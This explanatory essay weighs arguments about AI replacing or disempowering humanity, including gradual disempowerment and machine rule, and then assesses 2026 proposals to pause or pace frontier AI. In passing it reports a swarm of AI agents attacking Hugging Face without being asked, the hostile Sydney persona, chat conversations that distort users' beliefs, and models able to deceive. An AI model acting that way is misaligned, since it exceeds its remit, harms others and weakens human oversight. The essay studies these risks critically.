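Sutton (2026), in *The future of AI*, describes AI as the next big step in the development of the universe. According to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*, he wants people to approach it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* also reports his view that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be wrong, and that people might regard some of them as citizens. If machines can suffer, he is right that there is a moral objection to controlling them for human safety. But people could avoid this problem by not building such machines, so the objection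 doesn't show that people should hand over the world to AI.

### Shiller's argument for replacement

Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that people should replace themselves with artificial minds. He assumes that people will be able to give these minds any morally relevant trait, including consciousness, love and creativity. He also assumes that it will be fairly easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty, unfulfillable desires and decaying bodies.

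Shiller bases his moral premise on a judgment that most people accept, that it would be wrong to ruin the climate for later generations in return for a small gain to ourselves. It would be wrong even though the people in the ruined world might never have been born if we had chosen differently. Shiller sees no good way to separate this from a duty to make the future much better when that takes only a small sacrifice from us. Land, energy and materials are limited, so he thinks people should use them for the beings who would have the best lives. He concludes that once such beings are possible, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race".

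He rules out force and suicide. Instead, people would have fewer children, so each generation would be smaller than the last. If each were half the size of the one before, today's 8.2 billion people would dwindle to one after about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years. The last humans would live alongside their artificial descendants, who would keep them company.

The replacement Shiller describes is very different from a takeover by a misaligned superintelligence. His successors would flourish because their makers designed them to, whereas a machine that won a struggle for power would have whatever traits helped it win. A company that might lose control of its system therefore can't use his argument to defend that risk. His scenario also allows centuries to notice a mistake, far longer than an intelligence explosion would.

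Shiller answers several objections. If hardship gives life depth, designers could give the machines the right amount of it, and it would be a strange coincidence if humans already had that amount. Medicine might improve humans instead, but he expects starting afresh to be easier than repairing bodies and minds that evolution has shaped. Human bodies also need a lot of food and space. If humans matter because they add to the world's diversity, designed minds could be even more diverse, and people could keep a token human population in small communities.

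That last concession weakens the case for extinction, because Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light and machines could live on the rest. A planner who only added up happiness might still want Earth's share for the machines, if they could produce more happiness with it. But anyone who gives even slight weight to human attachments, or to the possibility that the machines are a mistake, has little reason to end humanity for less than a billionth more light.

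### What the successors might lack

Shiller's argument requires machines that feel. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a future full of technological marvels with nobody to enjoy them as "a Disneyland without children". Shiller thinks it is reasonable to doubt that people could ever know whether they had created conscious minds. He is still optimistic because artificial parts might one day do everything neurons do, in the same arrangement. Today's language models are not copies of a brain. They learn from human writing, which is full of descriptions of feelings, so they would talk about feelings whether or not they had any.

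Suppose the human future is worth 100 units of value, and machines could use the same resources to create 300 units if they are conscious and none if they aren't. Replacement then has the higher expected value if the chance that they are conscious is above one in three. If the machines could create 10,000 units, a chance just above 1% would be enough, and the argument starts to resemble Pascal's mugging. Keeping a human population would hedge against the possibility that no conscious beings remain.

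The successors could also be conscious and still lack much of what people value. A trillion minds that felt the same simple pleasure forever would satisfy few people except those who value only happiness. Daniel Faggella, the founder of a market research company, tries to set a higher standard with his idea of a "worthy successor", an AI so advanced that humanity would willingly cede control to it. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* describes the idea, and Samuel's *Inside the symposium where AI researchers debate creating humanity's 'worthy successor'* covers an event devoted to it.

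The standard is hard to meet if "willingly" means that people agree, because eight billion people have no way to give such consent, and the Politico poll suggests that many of them don't want AI to advance even at its present pace. The word could instead mean only that people would agree if they understood the machine well enough. Somebody would then have to judge this on everyone's behalf, most likely the successor itself or a person who already believes in it.

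In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, the philosopher John Danaher connects the idea with Scheffler's claim that people need others to live after them. He argues that artificial offspring could help meet this need and so make our own lives more meaningful. That seems right for some projects, since machines could complete a physical theory or go on performing Bach. But the cancer researchers in Scheffler's example want to cure people, and a world with only machines would have no cancer patients. Someone who hopes for grandchildren may not accept artificial offspring as a substitute either.

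### Whether preferring humans is a prejudice

Shiller compares attachment to our own species with bias in favour of one's own sex or race. In the 1970s, the philosopher Peter Singer popularised a similar charge, "speciesism", to criticise how people treat animals. On this view, if a being can be happy, it shouldn't matter what it is made of.

Bernard Williams gave the best-known defence of partiality in "The Human Prejudice", a posthumous essay published in 2006. Sutton asks people to step outside humanity and take "the point of view of the universe". Williams denied that the universe has a point of view. He argued that nothing is important or unimportant to it, so humans don't need to justify their special concern for one another from that standpoint. He also thought this concern differs from racism. Racists usually feel they have to invent some further fact about the people they despise,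 whereas people openly give and accept "she's a human being" as a reason for helping someone.

Williams imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who conclude that the world would be better without humans. He thought that even if someone found no error in their reasoning, the proper response would be to ask, "Which side are you on?" Singer replied that people ask the same question in wars and ethnic conflicts to silence doubts about their own side.

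Singer's reply shows that loyalty can't justify everything, but it could still justify some favoritism. Parents may spend their money on their own children instead of on more talented strangers, though they may not harm the strangers to do it. By the same reasoning, humans could refuse to create beings who would displace them, but would still owe decent treatment to any conscious machines that already existed.

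Williams's point about the universe is also less damaging to Shiller than to Sutton, because conscious machines would have a point of view and their happiness would matter to them. But until someone builds them, they are in the same position as unborn humans, and people disagree about whether it is a loss if such beings never exist. If extinction is so bad because it prevents countless happy lives, as Parfit's argument implies, then replacing humans with more numerous and happier beings looks like an improvement. This impersonal view gives the strongest case both against extinction and for replacement. People who oppose extinction on these grounds but also reject replacement need some further reason, such as partiality, consent or doubt about what the machines would feel.

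### How people could gradually lose control

Humans could also survive but lose power. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, suggests that AI systems might seize power, a few people might use AI to seize it from everyone else, or the world might become too complex for humans to understand and steer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence over civilisation and have no realistic way of getting it back.

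Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain how this could happen without any machine seeking power. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people can vote and choose what to buy. But these systems also need people to work, think, fight and obey, so they do badly if they neglect people too much. Kulveit and colleagues think the importance of this dependence is easy to underestimate because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

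People earn money by working, and companies make what people with money want. In the United States, pay for labour is about 60% of GDP and consumer spending is about 70%. If AI does the work more cheaply, companies that keep human staff and managers lose to those that don't. Young people and employers then have less reason to invest in human skills, which makes people even less competitive.

This might not feel like a loss at first. Suppose AI makes an economy ten times larger while the share of income that goes to workers falls from 60% to 6%. Workers earn as much in total as before, but the share of production that their spending directs falls by 90%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Absolute disempowerment comes later, if machines outbid humans for land, energy and materials, and people can't afford necessities even though the economy is booming.

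Culture has depended on people in a different way, because ideas need human minds to spread. A belief that destroys its believers therefore tends to disappear. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, dwindled from several thousand members in the nineteenth century to a handful. If machines write, recommend and increasingly read most text, an idea harmful to humans could spread without healthy humans to pass it on.

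Kulveit and colleagues give a small example of a pattern spreading from one AI model to others. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a volatile, sometimes hostile personality and called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and models from other companies can now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues agree with historians who think this need helped bring about public education and wider voting rights. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that taxed AI companies, ran its offices with AI and policed its streets with machines could ignore its citizens at much less risk. Elections might continue, with politicians relying on AI to propose, draft and interpret laws.

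If people lose influence in one system, such as the economy, they may not be able to recover it through another, such as the state. A government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income to replace lost wages, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes a tax on AI use, to be passed before governments lose the incentive to look after their people. It compares the danger to that in oil states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, where it claims most citizens live in abject poverty. This is false of Saudi Arabia and Oman. They are better examples of relative disempowerment, because their governments have used oil money to make many citizens comfortable while allowing them little say in politics. A token tax could produce the same arrangement, since it would give the state an income that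 doesn't come from its citizens' work.

The pressure would be even stronger if Growiec and Prettner are right that explosive growth requires machines to make the important decisions. The "handover" that Wang rejects could result from many separate decisions that each seemed sensible, without anyone choosing it. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping such a handover.

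### Objections to gradual disempowerment

The main objection is that humans would own the machines. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital. Owners could have AI systems invest for them, and governments could tax the machines' earnings. People who still had the money would also decide which culture to pay for. In an interview with David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, Wiblin raises the similar point that humans as a group don't lose income if they own and operate all the AI systems.

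But the group could be very small. The poorer half of American households own only about 2.5% of household wealth, so a world without wages would leave most people with almost nothing unless others supported them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts this and predicts an extreme concentration of power among humans, but disputes the claim that everyone would lose power. It asks why the few dozen people who run the leading states and companies would let themselves become irrelevant when truthful AI advisers could warn them in time. It guesses that a scenario in which AI does what its makers want and all humans still lose power is ten times less likely than extreme concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

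The difference may not matter much to most people, since they would have no influence in either case, but it does affect the choice of remedy. Technical work on making AI obey its owners would help the owners and might make everyone else's position worse.

Formal ownership may also fail to bring control. British tax officials work for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king neither sets the taxes nor spends the money. Kings lost that power through open conflict, however. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and a later revolution drove out James II. If power passed from humans to machines in a similar way, people would notice and fight.

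Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, focuses on this resistance. He objects that the gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse, so a society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. People act on what they expect, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Jedlička therefore predicts a "social singularity", an upheaval that people cause because they believe superintelligence is coming, whether or not it arrives.

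The public's preference for a pause in the Politico poll fits Jedlička's view that people would resist. Resistance can still fail, or make things worse by leading to violence. Kulveit and colleagues also expect some resistance, but think companies will use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that the slide would be smooth, but he doesn't show that resistance would succeed.

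Some early evidence bears on whether people would want to resist. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, using software that kept users' words private. It looked for conversations that could lead a user to believe something false, adopt a value judgement that wasn't their own, or act against their values. In some, users asked Claude to write all their messages to a romantic partner, over 50 to 100 exchanges, and apparently sent them almost unchanged. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

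Fewer than one conversation in a thousand carried a risk of severe distortion of beliefs, the most common severe problem. But users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of these harms. Such conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 among those that received user feedback, though the users giving feedback may have changed.

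The paper shares two authors with *Gradual Disempowerment* and links the two works' ideas. Teams of humans and AI might outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' work expressed the humans' values less well. The data come from one company's product and don't measure whether any institution has stopped serving people. But they weaken the assumption that people will resist losing control, because some people evidently enjoy giving it up.

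### Whether benign rule would be a loss

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also asks whether handing decisions to AI would be bad at all. Humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. If an aligned AI would govern better, refusing to let it could be a grave mistake.

For someone who cares only about happiness, a kind and competent machine ruler would be an improvement, but the power to remove it would still be valuable as insurance. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that the ruler's aims change for the worse, and nobody can remove it. The chance that it is still benevolent after 50 years is 36% (0.98^50). If people could remove it, they would be badly ruled only until they noticed the change. The case for delegating decisions to AI is therefore much stronger than the case for delegating them irrevocably, and most of the benefits of delegation don't depend on making it permanent.

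Many people also value self-government for its own sake. Citizens of a well-run colony can want independence even if they expect to govern themselves less efficiently. This isn't necessarily irrational, because they may care about making their own laws as well as having good ones. But independence would then mean worse government, and people who are starving or dying might reasonably choose the better ruler.

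### Losing human character

Some people hope to keep up with machines by changing themselves. *Bioethics and Transhumanism* (Porter, 2017) describes transhumanism as a movement to transform the human organism radically through technology, with the ultimate goal of becoming "posthuman". Its critics fear that people would lose something essential in the process, though they disagree about what.

C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer, made an early version of the criticism in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He argued that humanity's power over nature is the power of some people over others, exercised through nature. A generation that could shape its descendants' minds would not make them more powerful, because they would have to live with that generation's choices. The people in charge, whom he called the Conditioners, would have rejected all inherited values as mere products of conditioning,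 leaving only their own impulses to guide them. Lewis's point also applies to the definition of technological progress as growth in what people can do, since it matters who can do it and to whom.

Leon Kass, who chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics from 2001 to 2005, thought that revulsion at human cloning expressed a wisdom people can't fully put into words. He conceded that revulsion is not an argument and that people now accept some things that once disgusted them. Interracial marriage is an example, so disgust seems a poor guide on its own. Kass had a better argument about long life, suggesting that knowing our time is limited makes us take our lives seriously, and that someone with endless time might never commit to anything. This may be true of some people, but a person with a thousand healthy years could still lose a friend or miss an opportunity, and that might be enough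 to make them take life seriously.

In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued that people have equal rights because they share a human essence beneath their differences. He feared that genetic engineering could divide them into groups that no longer share it. He also thought that good and bad traits are intertwined, so that people who never felt jealousy would never feel love. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected to parents choosing their children's genes, because teenagers can dispute and reject their upbringing but not their genetic design. He feared that such children would no longer see themselves as solely responsible for their own lives, or as their designers' equals. He made an exception for preventing serious disease, because nearly anyone would consent to that.

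Bostrom replied in "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity" (2005). He distinguished two meanings of dignity: the moral status that entitles a being to respect, and nobility or excellence, which beings can have to different degrees. He saw no reason why posthumans should lack either. Societies have extended full moral status to slaves and women without taking it from anyone else, and they could extend it to posthumans. He also argued that human nature already depends on technology and society as well as genes, and that a hunter-gatherer might regard modern people as posthuman.

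Bostrom is persuasive about status, since the idea of respect is not limited to one kind of body. But his reply to Fukuyama depends on people behaving well. Societies extended rights slowly, often after violent struggles, and the excluded group was never a thousand times more capable than the rest. Unenhanced people might have to rely on the goodwill of those who had surpassed them.

Habermas's objection doesn't apply to adults who choose to change themselves. But competition can make that choice less free. If most surgeons had implants that made them safer, hospitals might stop hiring those who refused. Speed also matters, because someone who alters one trait and regrets it can warn others, but if a whole population changes quickly and all at once, there may be no one left who would see the loss. These risks are a reason to keep changes reversible and let people differ, but not to forbid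 all changes.

### Purpose when nobody needs to work

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom considers a future in which none of these dangers materialises and people stay human, free and rich while machines do all the work. He asks what would give life a point in what he calls a "solved world".

If people lost only their paid work, they could still fill their time with hobbies, family and learning. Bostrom thinks advanced technology would undermine many of these too. People would have less reason to exercise if a drug kept them fit, or to study if a machine could put knowledge directly into their brains. A parent might learn that a robot would raise their child better. At this stage, people would be redundant in their leisure as well as their jobs, because no result would require human effort.

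Bostrom lists five things that would remain. People could feel pleasure and have rich experiences, such as understanding something beautiful. They could do an activity for its own sake. They could set themselves artificial goals, as golfers do when they agree to get the ball into the hole without carrying it. And they could belong to traditions that machines can't continue for them, since a robot can't mourn a grandmother on her grandchild's behalf.

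Chess offers some support, since computers have been better than the best humans since the late 1990s and people still play in enormous numbers. But most players have other things in their lives that depend on them. The Austrian village of Marienthal is a less hopeful case. After its main factory closed around 1930, researchers found that the unemployed had far more free time but borrowed fewer library books and lost track of their days. They were also poor and had not chosen to stop working, so rich people in a world where nobody worked might do much better.

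Nothing on Bostrom's list quite replaces the knowledge that other people need you. The value of the Singularity depends partly on how much that matters. In Jones's model with a γ of 2, infinite wealth improves life by only a sixth, so an equally large loss of purpose would cancel the gain. Longer lives and the end of disease would still be worth having. Someone with a painful illness or an exhausting job would probably accept not knowing what to do all day in exchange for relief from it.

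### What each outcome would cost

How bad these outcomes are depends on what makes a future good. Some people count only happiness, whoever or whatever feels it, while others also count freedom, knowledge and achievement. Some count only the well-being of people now alive, and others value humanity's survival for its own sake. The table applies each view to the main outcomes, assuming that human lives would otherwise have been good.

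| Outcome | Only happiness counts | Only people now alive count | Freedom and achievement count too | Humanity matters for its own sake | Promised benefits that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction without successors | Loss | Loss, if it happens in their lifetimes | Loss | Loss | None |
| Violent replacement by happy machines | Gain, if the machines are happy enough | Loss | Loss for humans, perhaps outweighed by what the machines achieve | Loss | Machines get them, people don't |
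| Voluntary, gradual replacement by happy machines | Gain | Little loss, unless people despair at being among the last | Depends on whether the machines are free and continue human projects | Loss, unless the machines count as descendants | The last generations get them, then the machines |
| Replacement by machines that feel nothing | Loss | Loss if violent, little if gradual | Loss | Loss | None after the last human |
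| Comfortable life under machine rule | No loss while the ruler stays kind | No loss in comfort, but a loss for those who value self-government | Loss | Partial loss, since humans survive without power | Nearly all the food, cures and wealth, but with no guarantee that they last |
| Poverty under machine rule | Loss, unless the machines are happy enough to outweigh it | Loss | Loss | Partial loss, or total if humans die out | Few or none |
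| People freely change themselves | Gain, if they are happier | Gain, if they don't regret it | Gain or loss, depending on which abilities they keep | Loss only if the change removes what made them human | Nearly all |
| Humans stay in charge but have no need to work | Gain | Gain for most, loss for those who need to be needed | Mixed, with more freedom but less achievement | No loss | Nearly all |

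## Whether the benefits can be had without the danger

Most calculations about the Singularity compare taking a gamble with refusing it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects that this treats the risk as "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, when developers and governments can change the odds. If he is right, people might keep the cures and the crops while avoiding most of the danger, either by choosing which technologies to develop first or by giving safety research time to catch up.

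### Choosing what comes first

Bostrom proposed differential progress in a 2002 paper on existential risk, calling it "differential technological development". He thought people probably couldn't permanently stop a feasible technology that promised large profits, but could influence when it arrived. In biology, for example, he wanted to promote vaccines, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

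Small changes in when technologies arrive can be enough to avoid a danger. Suppose an engineered disease will become possible in 20 years and a vaccine against it in 25, which leaves the world unprotected for five years. Delaying the disease by three years and getting the vaccine three years sooner would close the gap, even though both technologies would still arrive.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain network Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, in his 2023 essay "My Techno-Optimism". He wants technology to advance quickly, especially where it makes defence easier than attack. Good defences would also reduce the need for the worldwide surveillance that Bostrom considers for a vulnerable world.

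Some technologies, such as air filters and germ-killing lamps, protect more than they threaten. If each person with a new airborne disease infects three others, a single case leads to about 59,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection. If filters and lamps prevent 70% of infections, each person infects only 0.9 others on average, and the outbreak dies out. Filters would work even against an unidentified disease, and a terrorist would have little use for them.

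Brain-computer interfaces, which connect the brain directly to a machine, are much harder to classify. Buterin hopes they will help people keep up with AI. Nielsen grants that they may help against a rogue superintelligence, but warns that they could create new opportunities for misuse. A device that lets a paralysed person type by thinking might also let a government monitor thoughts.

### Why technologies are hard to sort

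Researchers often can't predict what their work will lead to. Australian scientists trying to make mice infertile for pest control altered the mousepox virus and accidentally made it far deadlier. According to Nielsen, this has led to concern that a similar change could make smallpox just as deadly. An agency that judged research by its purpose would probably have approved the project.

Another example is Bostrom's 2002 paper, which recommends getting superintelligence early because it could reduce many other risks and people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway. If Bostrom, who introduced the idea of differential progress, could include superintelligence among the technologies to promote, governments will struggle to agree on a list.

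Many technologies are both useful and dangerous. In a 1955 essay that Nielsen quotes, von Neumann wrote that it is "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". Even research on making AI obey people carries risks, because a perfectly obedient superintelligence could do enormous damage for a dictator or a doomsday cult. Such research can also speed up AI development. For example, safety researchers helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback, which made chatbots useful enough to sell.

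The people who would steer technology have interests of their own. Buterin's protective technologies include cryptographic tools of the kind Ethereum's developers build. Many governments subsidise farming in ways most economists consider wasteful, because farmers are well organised. Similarly, an agency for safe technology could end up serving whoever lobbied it best. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a slowdown because they are spending so heavily, not because they are worried about safety.

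Differential progress doesn't require a verdict on every invention, so these objections don't defeat it. A government can pay for air filters and disease monitoring without deciding what to think of brain implants. More seriously, such defences might do little against a misaligned superintelligence, which could search for ways around them. Protective technology therefore doesn't remove the need to decide what to do about AI itself.

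### Which benefits need superintelligence

Many of the promised benefits don't require a machine that surpasses people at nearly everything. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, which helps researchers develop drugs, but it can't run a company or write a program. Self-driving cars don't need any skills beyond driving. AI forecasts already help Indian farmers, and governments could end most hunger with money and existing tools.

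Narrow systems that helped cure diseases one at a time would leave people far short of the 1,400 years of life in Bostrom's model. Demographers have estimated that curing every cancer would add only about three years to American life expectancy, because most of the people saved would later die of something else. For people to live much longer, medicine would have to repair nearly everything that goes wrong as the body ages, and nobody knows how to do that. The fastest economic growth would also need very general machines, because they would have to do almost every kind of work, but machines about as capable as people might be enough.

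Superintelligence might not deliver long lives quickly either. Nielsen describes the objection that science depends on facts people have to observe, some over long periods, so "an army of super-Einsteins may help surprisingly little". He expects superintelligence to remove many of today's bottlenecks but to run into new ones. For example, confirming that a treatment adds 50 years to people's lives could take decades, however clever its designer.

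People may also need superintelligence for the largest benefits only if they want them soon. Human researchers with narrow AI tools might learn to stop ageing in 200 years, but that would be too late for everyone now alive. The claim that the largest benefits require superintelligence is therefore much stronger on the person-affecting view.

The more benefits narrower systems provide, the less risk superintelligence could justify. In Jones's second model, the longer lives gained by halving mortality would alone justify an extinction risk of up to 25%. If narrow tools had already cut mortality by a quarter, superintelligence would add only the rest of the improvement, and the maximum justifiable risk would fall to about 14%.

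A policy of building only narrow systems needs a definition of "narrow". TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that computers have surpassed people at specialised tasks for decades, so regulators would have to decide when a system is superhuman at too many things. General-purpose models make this harder, because the same model can help design a drug and break into a computer network.

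### Proposals to slow down or stop

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, as well as strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed it. The ban would not apply to other kinds of AI. The statement didn't specify how to measure the consensus or who would enforce the ban.

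In July 2026, employees of AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". *America First*, by mtslive, connects it with the idea of slowing AI progress so that alignment research, and perhaps the wider economy, can catch up.

Amodei made a similar case in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). One of his reasons was that AI systems had begun to speed up their own development. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

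An Anthropic co-founder proposed three steps to pace AI development while training continues. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic committed to do on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wants to keep advanced chips from China and to stop its companies from copying American models.

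Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that their bill would ban superintelligence permanently and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until the government had set safety rules, according to Common Dreams. TechRadar reports that the government could break up companies that violated the law and imprison their executives for decades.

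A permanent ban would apply even if researchers later found a safe way to build superintelligence, so it would give up the benefits that might justify waiting. The conditional ban in the Statement on Superintelligence would still allow those benefits. But if nobody can measure whether the condition has been met, the ban might never be lifted, or a government might declare the condition met too early.

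### Opposition and what has happened since

Trump has rejected a slowdown. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes him saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Center for American Progress (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk endorsed the plan. He thought companies could keep new capabilities from the public, but that research itself was unlikely to slow.

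On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures could expose careless work, but the accord is voluntary, so a company can ignore it.

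In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz as hoping the two parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk. They may have to, because neither Democratic majority is large enough to override a presidential veto. Sanders plans to reintroduce his bill in January.

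Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, sets out five principles for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* says that companies would have to assess the risks when they began training a frontier model or using one internally, as well as when they released it. Regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Evaluators would work inside every leading company. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work. Regulators would also hold back models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but Amodei proposes no figures for the thresholds.

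Anthropic's own waiting period is only 14 days, though it could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company has also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said no security incident prompted the delay, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). The Bulgarian news site Actualno notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI have kept releasing frontier models since September.

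Critics want more than Amodei proposes. Casar responded that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the proposals but says evaluators haven't received the full access the companies promised. He also wants Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if it bound everyone. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but his first reason, that authoritarian states might get ahead, wouldn't apply to a pause that bound them too.

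### What a waiting period would change

Even a short waiting period could matter if AI progress became explosive. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, software quality doubles nine times in about 17 months, and the ninth doubling takes only two weeks. If each doubling required a new model and developers made no other improvements while they waited, a 14-day wait between doublings would stretch the 17 months to about 21, and a 90-day wait to about 41.

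A fixed wait also limits how fast progress can become. A 14-day wait would still allow up to 26 doublings a year, but a 90-day wait would allow only four. The longer wait would turn an explosion into growth that was still extremely fast but no longer accelerating. In practice the effect would be weaker, because people and older models could keep working on improvements during the wait. A law that restricted only the newest model would leave much of the feedback loop intact.

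### What a pause costs

If AI would save lives, delaying it means some people die who could have been saved. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If superintelligence would prevent a tenth of all deaths, about 700,000 more people would die during a six-week delay, and 12 million during a two-year delay. Counting only people now alive, a two-year delay would be expected to save as many lives as it lost if it lowered the risk of extinction by 0.15 percentage points, or by about 1.5 points if superintelligence would prevent every death.

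These losses are large, but if the risk is anywhere near 10%, safety research wouldn't have to be very successful to outweigh them. If the risk is 0.1%, a two-year pause couldn't make up for them on this count. And if nobody used the time well, the deaths would bring no benefit at any level of risk.

A stronger objection to pausing is that rivals might continue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful developer could launch today at a 5% risk of extinction, or pause for a year and reduce the risk to 3%. A careless rival would launch at a 20% risk. If there is a 30% chance that the rival launches first during the pause, the overall risk is 0.7 × 3% + 0.3 × 20%, or 8.1%. The pause lowers the overall risk only if the rival's chance of launching first is below about 12%.

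How likely this is depends on who pauses. Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so one company can't wait long. If a law bound all of them, the main remaining competitor would be China. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead over China is larger than Amodei thinks it is, and mtslive describes the United States as the only country that can produce a frontier model. Chinese companies that learn by copying American models would also slow down if those models improved more slowly. Bessent's argument is therefore much stronger against a long pause than against one of several months.

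A pause could also end with a dangerous jump. If companies stopped training frontier models but kept buying chips, their computing power would keep growing. At the fourfold yearly growth in Gan's scenario, the first model after a two-year pause could use 16 times as much computing power as the last one before it. Without the pause, developers would probably have built a model in between and might have learned from its failures.

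Governments could reduce this danger by raising the limit in steps when the pause ended, or by restricting hardware. In a 2025 follow-up essay, Buterin suggested preparing a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical time. That would prevent a stockpile from being used during the emergency, but would also interrupt many of the narrower systems that people already benefit from. Better algorithms could also accumulate, and they are harder to count than chips.

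### What a pause could buy

The best reason for a pause is that researchers can now study the kind of system they are worried about. Amodei thinks the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models then were too weak to deceive people or act coherently. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes spending an extra year or two on alignment now could greatly reduce the risk.

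His argument also suggests that a pause would be more useful later, when models are even closer to superintelligence. This is why the best policy in Bostrom's model is often to hurry first and pause just before launch. But waiting for the ideal moment is risky if nobody can recognise it. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei never explains why he believes people can build superintelligence safely, or how he would find out if they couldn't. A pause would be more valuable if developers said beforehand which results would make them extend it.

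Time also lets governments work out how to check that others are complying. Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* points out that rivals as well as allies joined the nuclear non-proliferation system, which includes international inspections. It acknowledges that talks on inspections for biological weapons collapsed in 2001, after the United States rejected the draft. AI may be easier to monitor than biology as long as frontier training needs huge data centres, but this advantage will shrink if better algorithms let smaller data centres do the same work.

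A pause could also give the public a real choice. Fithian wants companies to stop training new frontier models immediately, so that society can "deliberate broadly about how to proceed" while governments negotiate with China. Amodei also wants more time for public debate, but he would keep training. Elections and legislation take months or years, so people can influence the decision only if companies don't make it first. To get the public's consent, governments would still have to ask people what risks they would accept and act on the answer.
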